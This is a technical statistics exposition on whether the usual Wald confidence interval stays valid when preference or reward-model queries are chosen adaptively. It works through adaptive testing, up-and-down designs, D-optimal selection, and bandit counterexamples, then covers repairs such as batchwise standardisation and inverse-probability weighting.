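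The remaining part of N6, convergence at θ₀ to a nonrandom invertible matrix, depends on the query rule, so it needs a proof for each rule.

### A theorem for adaptive designs

Christensen, Stoltenberg and Hjort (2023), in *Asymptotic properties of adaptive designs through differentiability in quadratic mean*, give a theorem in which this is the main thing left to check. Each query can be any function of the earlier queries and answers, plus independent noise. In the 2025 version of the paper, Theorem 2.1 has four conditions:

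- The square root of the likelihood is nearly linear in θ over distances of order 1/√n, with a total squared error over all n queries that goes to zero.
- The fourth moments of the score terms have a common bound.
- The log-likelihood is concave.
- The averaged information at θ₀ tends in probability to an invertible matrix J.

The conclusion is that √n(θ̂ − θ₀) converges in distribution to N(0, J^(−1)).

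The first condition replaces the assumptions about second or third derivatives in earlier work on adaptive designs. For preference queries with bounded features, the squared error is of order 1/n² per query and so of order 1/n in total. The logistic log-likelihood is concave, and the fourth moments are at most M⁴, so the fourth-moment condition holds automatically. Christensen and colleagues describe that condition as an extra requirement due to dependence, since second moments are enough for independent and identically distributed data.

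For preference queries, one can derive the theorem more directly from Hjort and Pollard's expansion. Let A_n(h) be the log-likelihood at θ₀ + h/√n, relative to its value at θ₀. Then

A_n(h) = h′U_n − ½ h′Ī_n(θ₀)h − r_n(h), with U_n = S(θ₀)/√n,

where |r_n(h)| is at most 0.016 M³‖h‖³/√n. The expansion carries over from fixed queries because the bound on r_n holds for every possible sequence of queries.

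Ī_n(θ₀) tends to J by the fourth condition, so for each h, A_n(h) is close to the quadratic h′U_n − ½h′Jh, which peaks at J^(−1)U_n. Because both functions are concave, they are also uniformly close on any bounded region.

The last step shows that the two peaks are close. The parabola peaks at J^(−1)U_n, and on a small sphere of radius δ around that point it is at least ½λδ² below its peak, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of J. Once A_n differs from the parabola by less than a quarter of this amount, A_n is also higher at the centre than anywhere on the sphere. Since A_n is concave, its maximum is then inside the sphere. That maximum is at h = √n(θ̂ − θ₀), so √n(θ̂ − θ₀) is within δ of J^(−1)U_n. Since δ was arbitrary and U_n tends to N(0, J) by the martingale theorem, √n(θ̂ − θ₀) tends to N(0, J^(−1)). This implies consistency, so N1 needs no separate proof when the averaged information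 converges.

The information at θ̂ also tends to J, by the bound above. Coverage of the usual interval therefore tends to 95% at each fixed θ₀, so the interval is pointwise valid.

### Adaptive tests

The best-developed application is computerised adaptive testing, which exams such as the GMAT have used. The computer tends to pick a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. In the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the person and the question as the two competitors.

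To translate it, let θ be the unknown reward of a new response and b the known reward of a reference response. A correct answer corresponds to a win for the new response. θ is the only unknown, and its feature is 1 on every query. b enters the log-odds as a known offset, which doesn't affect the argument.

Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, analyse the rule that maximises the information at the current estimate. The developer first varies the reference response until she has seen at least one win and one loss, so that the MLE exists. After that, she chooses a reference response whose reward b equals the current estimate θ̂. They prove that θ̂ converges to θ with probability one and that its error is asymptotically normal with variance 4/n.

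No choice of reference responses could do better, because each answer carries Fisher information of at most 1/4. After 400 comparisons the standard error is about 0.1, the same as if the developer had known θ from the start and always used an equally good reference response. As θ̂ approaches θ, each comparison becomes close to a fair coin toss and adds nearly 1/4, so the average information settles at 1/4 whatever happened early on.

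The same reasoning justifies keeping the pilot answers in a two-stage design. Suppose the true reward θ is 1. The developer uses 200 answers to compare the new response with a reference of reward 0, estimates θ, and then uses 800 more to compare it with a reference whose reward equals that estimate. The pilot contributes 200 × 0.197, or 39, to the information, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.16. If the pilot estimate is exactly right, the second stage contributes 200. If it is off by 0.32, or two standard errors, the second stage still contributes 195. The standard error from all 1,000 answers is 0.065 in both cases, so the pilot's error barely affects the information. Discarding the pilot answers would raise the standard error to 0.071.

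Chang and Ying also study the two-parameter logistic model, in which the log-odds are *a*(*θ* − *b*). Test designers call *a* the discrimination of a question. For reward models, *θ* could be the unknown value of one worked example. Suppose the new response has *a* more worked examples than the reference, and the reference has other advantages that the developer knows are worth *ab*. Then *a* is the difference between the two responses on the feature whose value is unknown.

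The developer again sets b to the current estimate, but she may choose each a in any way she likes from a fixed range [m, M] with m > 0, including by looking at earlier answers. The estimate is always consistent. For a normal limit, Chang and Ying add the condition that

Σ a_i² / v_n → 1 in probability, for some nonrandom sequence v_n.

This is the stability condition for a single unknown, because each query's information approaches a_i²/4. If the developer tosses a coin to choose between a = 1 and a = 2, the condition holds with v_n = 2.5n. Since v_n does not have to be proportional to n, the condition also holds if the developer switches between the two values in longer and longer blocks fixed in advance. Under the condition, ½√(Σ a_i²) (θ̂ − θ) tends to N(0, 1). The printed theorem omits the factor ½, but their result for the Rasch model, where every a_i is 1, shows that it is needed.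 They also prove that the analyst can compute the standard error from the information at θ̂, as the usual interval does.

Both ends of the range matter. With a_j = 1/j, the total information cannot exceed ¼ Σ 1/j², which is about 0.41, so the standard error stays above 1.56 however many answers are collected. A fixed list of increasingly similar pairs would fail in the same way, so adaptivity is not the cause.

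In the other example, a_k = k³. Suppose the starting estimate is more than 1 + π²/6, or about 2.64, below the truth and the first several answers are losses. After that, the new response wins every comparison, since its opponents are much weaker and the large a_k makes the outcome almost certain. Each win raises the estimate only slightly, because a shift of 1/k² already changes the log-odds of query k by k, which is enough to make the latest win probable under the estimate. The upward steps add up to less than π²/6, so the estimate always stays more than 1 below the truth. Chang and Ying prove that this happens with positive probability, so the estimate is inconsistent. The example cannot occur when the features are bounded.

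Consistency is easier to establish than asymptotic normality. *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (Wang, Fellouris and Chang, 2015) extends the theory to multiple-choice questions where each wrong option has its own probability. It shows that the MLE is strongly consistent under any selection strategy if the question parameters stay in a bounded set. It proves asymptotic normality only for the strategy that maximises the information at the current estimate.

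### Rules that keep moving

In Chang and Ying's design the queries converge, but the averaged information can settle even when they don't. One example is the Bruceton or "up-and-down" design, which NATO and the US Department of Defense use to test explosives. An engineer drops a weight on a sample, then lowers the height by one step if the sample explodes and raises it by one step if it doesn't. The further the height is from the middle, the more likely the next step is to move it back, so the share of trials at each height settles to a fixed value, and the averaged information settles too. Christensen and colleagues prove that the MLE is asymptotically normal under this design.

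One adaptive design for a reward model compares a new response with a series of reference responses whose rewards are one unit apart. After a win, the new response is compared with the next stronger reference, and after a loss, with the next weaker one. If its true reward equals that of one of the references, then in the long run 35% of comparisons use that reference and 24% use each of its two neighbours. The average information per comparison tends to 0.199, so the standard error after 400 comparisons is about 0.112, compared with 0.100 for the best possible design.

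This no longer holds if the rule is reversed so that wins lead to weaker opponents. The opponents then move to one end of the ladder, one of the two outcomes eventually stops occurring, and the MLE may not exist.

For some widely used designs, nobody has proved whether the information settles. One is the Langlie design, another official method for testing explosives. It sets the next level halfway between the current one and an earlier one, found by counting back to a point where successes and failures balance. Christensen and colleagues simulated this design and a modified version for which they could prove a normal limit, with 100,000 datasets per setting. They computed nominal 95% intervals for the median by a more accurate method than the Wald interval and measured coverage among the intervals of finite length. With 50 trials, coverage ranged from 80% to 90% for the original design and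 from 93% to 96% for the modified one. With 100 trials, the ranges were 87% to 92% and about 95% to 96%.

The simulations can't show that the original design fails in the limit, since its coverage was still improving. But they suggest that an analyst shouldn't assume a normal limit for an adaptive design just because similar designs have one.

### Several features at once

Almost any sensible query gives some information about a single unknown parameter, but when there are several, a query rule can gather a lot of information in some directions and very little in others. Christensen and colleagues also apply their theorem to the Robbins-Monro design, in which the tested level converges to the median. But if both the intercept and the slope of the response curve are unknown, the averaged information tends to a matrix of rank one, which is not invertible. They describe this difficulty in another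 version of the paper, and it means Theorem 2.1 does not cover that case.

How much information does each direction need? A simple bound gives one answer for preference queries. Restrict θ to a ball and define c, the smallest slope of the logistic function, as in the check of N1. Concavity then gives

‖θ̂ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖S(θ₀)‖ / (c λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ x_i x_i′.

The score terms are uncorrelated under any query rule, so the typical size of S(θ₀) is at most M√n/2. The MLE is therefore consistent under any rule that makes λ_min grow faster than √n.

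For linear regression, the requirement is far weaker. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, proved strong consistency and asymptotic normality when the regressors can depend on earlier outcomes. Consistency requires λ_min to go to infinity and to grow faster than the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which is close to the weakest possible condition. With bounded features, information in the least-studied direction must grow somewhat faster than log n.

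This theory assumes that the errors are martingale differences with a bounded conditional moment of order slightly above two. Preference answers satisfy the moment condition because |y − p| is never larger than 1. Chen, Hu and Ying used the same condition in 1999, according to *Convergence of least squares estimators in the adaptive Wynn algorithm* (2019). Lai (1994) extended the approach to nonlinear regression in *Asymptotic Properties of Nonlinear Least-Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression-Models*.

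A normal limit requires more than consistency. If directions gain information at different rates, a single normalizing sequence is not enough. The martingale theorem still applies when there are nonrandom matrices B_n such that B_n^(−1) I(θ₀) B_n^(−1) tends to the identity and the largest ‖B_n^(−1)x_i‖ tends to zero.

For D-optimal selection, the rule that Shen and colleagues use in batches, there is a proof that the information settles. Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe (2019), in *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response*, study the version that picks one query at a time. Given the current estimate, it picks the query with the largest value of

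p(1 − p) x′ Ī_n^(−1) x,

which is the query that increases the determinant of the information matrix most.

The proof first shows that this rule collects information in every direction, even if the estimates that guide it are poor. With d features, a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that the best available query always has a value of at least d. A query that already makes up a share w of the data has a value of at most 1/w, so once its share exceeds 1/d, the rule chooses another query with a higher value. A similar bound applies to clusters of nearly identical queries, so the averaged information stays bounded away from zero in every direction.

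This makes the MLE consistent. The rule then behaves increasingly like one that uses θ₀ itself, and the average information matrix approaches its D-optimal value. Several mixes of queries may be D-optimal, but they all have the same information matrix at θ₀ because the log determinant is strictly concave. The limit is therefore fixed and invertible, and Freise and colleagues conclude that the MLE is asymptotically normal. *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) extends this kind of result to rules that choose several points at a time, which is closer to how developers collect preference data.

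These results probably provide the strongest support for using the usual interval after active learning. They assume a fixed, compact set of possible queries, a compact set of parameter values with the truth in its interior, and a fixed number of features. In online RLHF the policy keeps generating new responses, so assuming a fixed, compact query set needs separate justification.

### How fixed the limit has to be

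A nonrandom limit is sufficient but not necessary for the interval to survive. Suppose the first answer decides whether the developer uses a = 1 or a = 2 on all later queries in Chang and Ying's design. The averaged information tends to 1/4 in some repetitions and to 1 in others, so no nonrandom v_n works. The error √n(θ̂ − θ) converges in distribution to a mixture of two normal distributions with variances 4 and 1. *The Effects of Adaptation on Maximum Likelihood Inference for Non-Linear Models* (2018) derives a normal mixture of this general type for a two-stage design.

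The usual interval still works in the example because the analyst computes the standard error from the queries actually asked. Conditional on the first answer, the remaining queries form a stable design, and one answer has a negligible effect on the final score. The error divided by its standard error therefore tends to N(0, 1) for either first answer. A refinement of the martingale theorem gives the same conclusion whenever the averaged information along one growing sequence of queries converges to an invertible limit, even if that limit differs between repetitions.

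*Inference and sequential design* (*Biometrika*, 1985) argues that an analyst can sometimes, but not always, ignore a sequential design asymptotically. Ignoring the design is riskiest when the answers that determine the mix of queries also remain a substantial share of the data. For example, a developer might use a fifth of her queries on a pilot and the rest on whichever of two features looked better. If the features are equally good, noise in the pilot decides the mix, and the pooled estimates need not be close to normal.

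## The case that the usual interval fails

A single adaptive decision can raise the miss rate of a 95% interval from 5% to 8.3%. Researchers who study adaptive data collection consider such decisions typical, and they have proved that the normal limit fails for several of the most common query rules.

### One decision after 400 answers

The developer with two features can now ask 800 queries. She starts with 400 type 1 queries, which compare responses with and without a worked example, and computes the usual interval for the reward gap θ₁. If the interval excludes zero, she considers the matter settled and uses the other 400 for type 2 queries, which test the closing summary. If it includes zero, she asks 400 more type 1 queries. At the end she fits the model to all the answers and reports the usual interval for θ₁. Suppose the true value of θ₁ is zero.

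The miss rate calculation assumes a full set of 800 type 1 answers, of which she may see only the first 400. These answers are independent, so Hoadley's theorem applies separately to the estimates after 400 and 800 answers. The two estimates are also jointly normal. *Finite-sample bounds to the normal limit under group sequential sampling* (Aronowitz and Bartroff, 2023) credits the proof of joint normality to Jennison and Turnbull (1997), whose conditions are nearly the same as N1 to N8 but have to hold at every look at the data.

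Let Z₁ be the error of the estimate from the first 400 answers, divided by its standard error of 0.1, and let Z₂ be the same for the second 400. Both are standard normal, and they are independent. The error after all 800 answers, divided by its own standard error, is (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2. The final interval misses zero in two cases:

- |Z₁| > 1.96. This has probability 0.050. The developer moves on to type 2, so the interval that misses is the one she reports.
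- |Z₁| ≤ 1.96 but |Z₁ + Z₂| > 1.96√2, or about 2.77. With φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function, this has probability

∫ φ(z) [1 − Φ(2.77 − z) + Φ(−2.77 − z)] dz = 0.033, with z running from −1.96 to 1.96.

The total miss rate is 8.3%, compared with 5% if she had always asked 800 type 1 queries. About two thirds of the first-batch intervals that exclude zero would include it again after 400 more answers, but under her rule she never collects those answers. The miss rate rises with more checks, to about 14% if she checks after each of five batches of 400 and moves on the first time the interval excludes zero.

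The interval can also cover the true value too often. Suppose she double-checks surprising results by asking 400 more type 1 queries only if the first interval excludes zero. Then the final interval misses only if both intervals would have missed, which has probability 0.017. The coverage is 98.3%, and the interval is wider than it needs to be.

### Why the standard error does not correct for this

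The usual interval does account for how many type 1 queries she asked. Each answer carries information of 1/4, so the averaged information for θ₁ is 100/800 = 0.125 if she moves on and 200/800 = 0.25 if she stays. The corresponding standard errors are 0.1 and 0.07, which are correct for samples of those sizes.

The usual interval fails because the information depends on the score. At the true value, the score for θ₁ is 10Z₁ if she moves on and 10(Z₁ + Z₂) if she stays. She moves on only when the score is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. The interval therefore always misses when she moves on, where the averaged information is 0.125, and misses 3.5% of the time when she stays, where it is 0.25. Dividing by the standard error puts the two cases on the same scale, but the distribution is still not normal in either case.

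Random information alone would not make the interval fail. Suppose she moves on with probability 0.05, regardless of the answers. The averaged information has the same distribution as before, 0.125 in 5% of repetitions and 0.25 in the rest. But Z₁ is now standard normal whether or not she moves on, so the interval misses the true value exactly 5% of the time.

The interval for θ₂, when she has one, is also fine, for the same reason as an interval from the second stage of a pilot design. Only the interval for θ₁ is affected, because its estimate includes the answers she used to make the decision.

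### Bandit algorithms

Many query rules make decisions like this over and over. The best studied are bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose one of several options, called arms, and see a noisy outcome. In preference learning, each arm could be a new response that annotators compare with a fixed reference response, and the outcome could be whether it wins. The aim is usually to choose good arms often while still learning about the others. Three rules are standard:

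- ε-greedy chooses the arm with the best average so far, except that with a small probability ε it chooses at random.
- Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best one.
- The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) chooses the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end.

*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) studies ordinary least squares under these rules. With two arms, least squares takes the difference between the arms' average outcomes. Choices are made in two batches of n. The first batch splits evenly between the arms on average, and the second follows the rule, with both arms' probabilities kept away from zero. If the arms are equally good, the estimate's error divided by its standard error does not become normal as n grows. The paper proves this in detail for Thompson sampling and gives similar results for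 ε-greedy and UCB.

Under Thompson sampling, the posterior probability that arm 1 is better tends to 1 if it is better and to 0 if it is worse. If the arms are tied, this probability does not settle on one value, and its distribution tends to uniform between 0 and 1. Increasing n makes the estimates more precise, but the true difference between the arms is zero, so noise still determines how the second batch is split.

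The theorem assumes normal noise, but yes-or-no answers lead to the same limit. Their averages over large batches are close to normal, and the MLE for one arm, the log-odds of its win rate, is a smooth function of the average.

For ε-greedy, the limit has an explicit form. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the standardised errors of arm 1 and the other arm in the first batch, and Z₃ the standardised error of arm 1's new outcomes in the second. If the arms are tied, the final error for arm 1, divided by its standard error, tends to

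(Z₁ + √(2 − ε) Z₃)/√(3 − ε) if Z₁ > Z₂,
(Z₁ + √ε Z₃)/√(1 + ε) if Z₁ < Z₂.

Each line on its own describes a standard normal variable. But the rule picks the first line when arm 1's early results are high by chance, and a lot of new data then pulls the estimate back down. When the early results are low by chance, the rule picks the second line, and little new data arrives to correct the estimate. With ε = 0.1, the estimate is therefore too low by about 0.10 standard errors on average.

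Even though the limit isn't normal, the usual two-sided interval still misses exactly 5% of the time in this two-batch case. Changing the sign of every Z turns a lucky arm 1 into an unlucky one but doesn't change the size of any error. So half of each line's 5% of misses fall where the rule uses that line, and the two lines contribute 2.5% each. The misses are not evenly split between the two sides, however. With ε = 0.1, the interval is entirely below the truth about 2.8% of the time and entirely above it about 2.2%. The symmetry argument doesn't apply to the developer's 800-query rule, because that rule depends on the size of Z₁ and not on its sign.

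This symmetry argument does not extend to a long series of batches, and the usual method failed in simulations with more batches. Zhang and colleagues simulated two tied arms in batches of 25, kept each arm's selection probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and repeated each experiment 100,000 times. The test based on least squares rejected the true hypothesis of no difference more often than its nominal 5%. In separate simulations with 25 batches and Thompson sampling, coverage was also below 95% when the difference between the arms was small compared with the noise.

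The usual interval can also fail without batches. Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021, *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*) ran ε-greedy one choice at a time for 1,000 choices, with ε = 0.1 and two arms that each had a mean outcome of 0.3. Over 5,000 repetitions, the distribution of the averaged information for one arm had two separate peaks, one for each arm the rule could come to favour. The standardised estimate was far from normally distributed.

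### An older counterexample

The problem was familiar in time-series analysis long before bandits became popular. Lai and Wei, whose stability condition is the basis for the positive results, also gave an example in which the condition fails and least squares is not asymptotically normal. As Khamaru and colleagues describe it, the example is an autoregression with a unit root:

y_t = θ y_(t−1) + e_t, with true value θ = 1,

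where the e_t are independent noise terms. Each observation becomes the explanatory variable for the next, so the "design" consists entirely of earlier outcomes. At θ = 1 the series is a random walk.

Take noise with variance 1 and start the walk at zero. The score is Σ y_(t−1)e_t and the information is Σ y_(t−1)². Squaring both sides of y_t = y_(t−1) + e_t and adding up gives

Σ y_(t−1)e_t = ½ ( y_n² − Σ e_t² ).

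For large n, Σ e_t² is close to n, and y_n is roughly normal with variance n. The score is therefore negative whenever the walk ends within √n of its starting point, which happens 68% of the time. The estimate's error has the same sign as the score, so the estimate is too low in 68% of repetitions. If it had a normal limit centred on the truth, it would be too low in 50%.

The information and the score are related here too. A walk that moves far from zero accumulates a lot of information and also tends to end far from zero, which makes the score large and positive. The information grows like n², but its ratio to n² stays random.

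This example shows that martingale differences, light-tailed noise and a consistent estimator are not enough to guarantee a normal limit. It does not carry over directly to preference queries, because its explanatory variable grows without bound, whereas feature differences are normally bounded.

### When random information is harmless

In *The Effects of Adaptation on Maximum Likelihood Inference for Non-Linear Models*, Flournoy, May and Tommasi study a two-stage design in which the information also stays random, but the interval survives. As in the pilot design described earlier, the experimenter uses a first stage to choose the best design for the second, but she fits the model to both stages together. The size of the first stage stays fixed while the second grows, and the noise is normal with variance σ². They prove that

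√n(θ̂ − θ) → σ M^(−1/2) Z,

where M is the information matrix of the second-stage design, up to the factor σ², and Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables. M is random because it depends on the first-stage outcomes. But Z is independent of M, so multiplying the error by M^(1/2)/σ leaves a standard normal vector. Such a limit is called mixed normal: once M is known, the error is normal, and only its variance differs between repetitions.

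The experimenter has to use the information of the design she actually ran. The paper points out that the variance of the limit is σ² times the average of M^(−1), which is not the inverse of the average information. In the earlier example, where the first answer decides whether all later queries use a = 1 or a = 2, the variance of √n(θ̂ − θ) averages 2.5 over the two cases, but the inverse of the average information is 1.6. An interval based on 1.6 would miss about 11% of the time, while the usual interval misses 5% of the time.

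The randomness does not invalidate the interval because, as in that example, the averaged information converges in each repetition and the answers that determine its limit make up a share of the data that shrinks to zero. Hall and Heyde's 1980 book on martingale limits has general theorems for this case.

In the 800-query example, by contrast, the first batch has to grow with the total. With 8,000 queries the developer would decide after 4,000 answers, and she might well decide differently than she did after 400. The averaged information never converges within a repetition, although its distribution stays the same, at 0.125 with probability 5% and 0.25 with probability 95%. The answers that determine it are always at least half of the type 1 data.

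There is a more general way to tell the two situations apart, which is to ask whether a tiny change in the true parameter would change the distribution of the information. Let S be the limit of the score divided by √n, and W the limit of the averaged information. By Hjort and Pollard's expansion, moving the truth from θ to θ + h/√n multiplies the probability of each outcome by about exp(hS − ½h²W). Suppose this leaves the distribution of W unchanged for every h. Then the average of that factor must be 1 at each value of W, so

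E[ exp(hS) | W ] = exp(½h²W).

The right-hand side is the moment generating function of a normal variable with variance W. So S/√W is standard normal whatever the value of W, and the usual interval works. Sweeting's 1980 work on maximum likelihood uses a uniformity condition of this kind to get a normal limit with random information.

A first stage of fixed size passes this test because it can't detect a change of order 1/√n in the parameter. The developer's rule fails it because raising θ₁ from 0 to 0.1, one standard error of the first batch, raises the probability that she moves on from 5% to 17%. When the distribution of W shifts like this, the ratio may still have the right coverage by luck, as under two-batch ε-greedy, but this isn't guaranteed.

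### The reply that exact ties are rare

Defenders of the usual interval can point out that all of these failures depend on the two responses being exactly equally good, which they hardly ever are. If θ₁ is 0.4, the new response wins about 60% of the time and the first interval excludes zero with probability 0.975. The developer then almost always moves on, and the averaged information is nearly always about 0.12. The final interval's coverage is 96.7%, slightly more than she asked for. With batches of 1,600, she practically always moves on, and coverage is 95%.

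Zhang and colleagues prove a result that supports this reply. If the arms differ and the rule always keeps each arm's probability of being chosen above some fixed level, the least-squares estimate is asymptotically normal under ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and UCB. For example, with ε = 0.1 and 25 batches, the share of choices that go to the better arm tends to a fixed number, 93.2%, so the stability condition holds.

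But "asymptotically" here means that the gap stays fixed while the number of answers grows. The same two-normal calculation gives the miss rate of the 800-query rule at other gaps:

| True gap θ₁ | True win rate | First interval excludes zero | Final interval misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5% | 8.3% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 8% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 17% | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 51% | 5.0% |
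| 0.4 | 59.9% | 97.5% | 3.3% |

The interval misses too often whenever the gap is small compared with the standard error, not only when it is zero. The normal limit doesn't show this because it is taken with the gap fixed at a nonzero value. Collecting more data only moves the problem to smaller gaps. With 40,000 answers per batch, the standard error from the first batch is 0.01, and the miss rate is 6.3% at a gap of 0.005. However large the batches are, some nonzero gap has a miss rate close to 8.3%.

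So the interval is pointwise valid at every gap except zero, but it is not uniformly valid. Pointwise validity means that for each gap there is a sample size beyond which coverage is close to 95%. Uniform validity means that one sample size works for all gaps. A developer needs something like uniform validity, because she can't tell whether her sample is large enough without knowing the gap. Zhang and colleagues add that the bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the data, also relies on uniform convergence, so it doesn't easily solve the problem.

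Autoregression shows the same pattern. According to *On asymptotic normality of sequential LS-estimates of unstable autoregressive processes* (2008), the least-squares estimate has a normal limit at every θ strictly between −1 and 1, but not at the boundary. Lai and Siegmund (1983) obtained a limit that is uniform over the whole range, including the boundary, by using a stopping rule to determine how long to observe the series.

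### Gaps the size of a standard error

To study the cases that a fixed-gap limit misses, statisticians let the true parameter change with the sample size. Hirano and Porter (2023), in *Asymptotic Representations for Sequential Decisions, Adaptive Experiments, and Batched Bandits*, do this for experiments with a fixed number of batches. They set the parameter to θ₀ + h/√n, called a local alternative, so that a gap of one standard error stays one standard error however large n is. The normal limit holds at every local alternative when queries are fixed in advance, as Philippou and Roussas's result implies, but under an adaptive rule the limit can depend on h, as the rows of the table do.

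Hirano and Porter show that any such experiment behaves in the limit like a much simpler one with normal observations. For two arms and two equal batches, the first batch becomes a pair of normal variables with means h₀ and h₁. The rule uses this pair to set each arm's share of the second batch, which becomes another normal pair with variances that depend on those shares. Anything the rule and the analyst can achieve in large samples can also be achieved with these four variables. Under Thompson sampling with tied arms, the pooled difference in means is not normal in this simpler experiment either, because the shares are random and depend on the first pair.

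With a standard error of 0.1, the undercoverage in the table is noticeable at gaps up to about 0.1, or win rates between 47.5% and 52.5%. Such near-ties are likely to be common when both responses come from the same well-trained policy, as in the later rounds of Anthropic's iterated RLHF. A reward model with thousands of weights will probably also have many weights within a standard error of zero. Developers tend to want intervals most for close comparisons, since a 90% win rate is clearly better than even without one.

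The usual interval can fail when the query rule sends queries in different directions depending on which side of a threshold an estimate falls, and the true value is close to that threshold. Near-ties alone do not make it fail. Chang and Ying's rule produces them on purpose by matching each response with an equally good opponent, yet its averaged information converges to 1/4 and the interval remains valid.

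The pooled estimate may still be worth keeping when this happens. Hirano and Porter compared tests for a difference between two arms under Thompson sampling, with equal variances and two equal batches. One used the pooled difference in means, with a cutoff corrected for its true distribution when the arms have equal means. The other was Zhang and colleagues' alternative, which standardises each batch separately. The pooled test was more likely to detect a real difference at every size they considered, and it came very close to the best that any test could do. They caution that this is a single scenario, but in it the pooled estimate had lost almost none of the information in the data, and only the normal cutoff of 1.96 standard errors was wrong.

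## Changing the estimator or the query rule to restore a normal limit

The pooled estimate can lose its normal limit when its information is random and depends on the same answers as its error. To restore the limit, a developer can reweight the answers so that the variance of the score no longer depends on which queries were chosen, or use a query rule under which the information, suitably scaled, converges to a constant.

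### Standardising each batch separately

Zhang and colleagues accompanied their counterexamples for batched bandits with a repair. When a batch begins, the past has already determined how the rule will pick that batch's queries. Given the past, the batch is therefore an ordinary non-adaptive sample. The developer fits the model to batch b alone, which gives an estimate θ̂_b of the reward gap and a standard error se_b. If the batch is large, Z_b = (θ̂_b − θ)/se_b is close to standard normal whatever happened earlier. The Z_b are then approximately independent, and Σ w_b Z_b is approximately N(0, 1) for any fixed weights with Σ w_b² = 1. Solving for θ gives the interval

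Σ(w_b/se_b)θ̂_b / Σ(w_b/se_b) ± 1.96 / Σ(w_b/se_b).

She has to fix the weights before she sees any answers. Pooling all the data is equivalent to setting w_b proportional to 1/se_b. The later standard errors depend on the earlier answers, so the weight on the first batch would depend on that batch's own error.

The method also needs some information about θ in every batch. In the 800-query example, the developer asks no type 1 queries in the second batch if the first interval excludes zero, so Z₂ is missing in exactly the repetitions where the first estimate is far off. Suppose she instead reserves at least 40 of the second 400 queries for type 1. If she moves on, the two standard errors are 0.1 and 0.316, and equal weights give a margin of ±0.211, which is wider than the ±0.196 from the first batch alone. Pooling would give ±0.187. Setting w₁² = 0.9 also reduces the margin to ±0.187, but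 widens it from ±0.139 to ±0.155 if she stays with type 1. Coverage tends to 95% with either choice of weights, including when the gap is close to zero.

The minimum share becomes a serious constraint when there are many features. A batch of 50 queries, as in the experiments of *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, has an information matrix of rank at most 50, so it can't identify 4,096 weights. Each batch would need several times as many answers as there are features, spread over all directions.

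### Weighting each answer by its query probability

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, weight individual answers instead, which does not require batches. As before, let q_i(x) be the probability, given the past, that the rule picks query x at step i. Let r(x) be a set of reference probabilities that the developer fixes in advance, for example equal ones. Each answer gets the weight

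W_i = √( r(x_i) / q_i(x_i) ),

and θ̂ solves the weighted score equation

Σ W_i (y_i − p_i) x_i = 0.

The weight is known before the answer arrives, so each term still has mean zero given the past at the true θ. For the variance, average over the queries that the rule might have picked:

Σ_x q_i(x) · [r(x)/q_i(x)] · p_x(1 − p_x) xx′ = Σ_x r(x) p_x(1 − p_x) xx′.

The rule's probabilities cancel, leaving a fixed matrix V that is the same at every step, so the martingale central limit theorem applies and the weighted score divided by √n tends to N(0, V). The weight uses the square root of r/q because the full ratio would leave r²/q in the variance, which still depends on the rule's probability q. With two query types and r = 1/2, a type 1 answer gets weight 0.75 if the rule had picked type 1 with probability 0.9, and 2.24 if the probability was 0.1. If the answers are coin tosses, the expected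 contribution to the variance is 1/8 in both cases.

The resulting confidence region is uniformly valid, so it remains valid under near-ties. The theorem requires a correct preference model and a ratio r/q that stays between two positive constants. It also requires that earlier answers do not affect which prompts and candidate responses appear. Online RLHF violates this last condition, because the policy that writes the responses has learned from earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues note that the weights could correct for this kind of change in the distribution of prompts and responses if its probabilities were known. A developer can compute the probability that a language model writes a given response, but for long texts the ratios would probably vary by many orders of magnitude.

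An interval for a single reward gap raises a second complication, because the weights fix the variance of the score but leave the curvature of the weighted log-likelihood random. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove coverage for a confidence ellipsoid for the whole vector θ and project it to obtain intervals. Projection raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.45 for two features, 4.28 for ten and about 65 for 4,096. If every query type has its own feature, as in the developer's example, the matrices are diagonal and 1.96 is enough.

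Their simulations include a logistic model with six parameters and two arms that are equally good in every context. Thompson sampling chose the arms, with probabilities kept between 0.05 and 0.95. Over 5,000 repetitions, nominal 90% regions from the ordinary MLE covered the true values too rarely, and larger samples did not improve coverage. The weighted regions had reliable coverage, and even the conservative projected regions had volumes comparable to those from the ordinary MLE.

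### Rules that always take the top-scoring query

The weights work only if every query has a known, nonzero probability. In *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, Bibaut, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2021) use related weights to estimate the average outcome of a decision policy. They point out that UCB does not meet this requirement, because the past completely determines its next choice. D-optimal selection as Shen and colleagues use it doesn't meet it either, because the top-scoring batch has probability one and every other batch has probability zero. The sum in the variance formula then covers only the chosen queries, so the variance depends on the past again.

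The developer can try to restore a normal limit by randomising her choice of query, drawing from r with probability ε and otherwise taking the top-scoring query. Randomising by itself reduces the information only slightly. If random queries are half as informative as the best ones, ε = 0.1 lowers the information by 5% and lengthens the confidence interval by 2.6%.

The loss from weighting can be much larger. Suppose the pool has 10,000 candidates and r gives them equal probability. An ordinary random draw then gets a weight of about 3.2 and a top-scoring query about 0.01, so the 90% of answers that the developer selected deliberately barely affect the estimate. If all queries were equally informative about a single unknown, the weighted estimate would use only about 11% of the information in the data.

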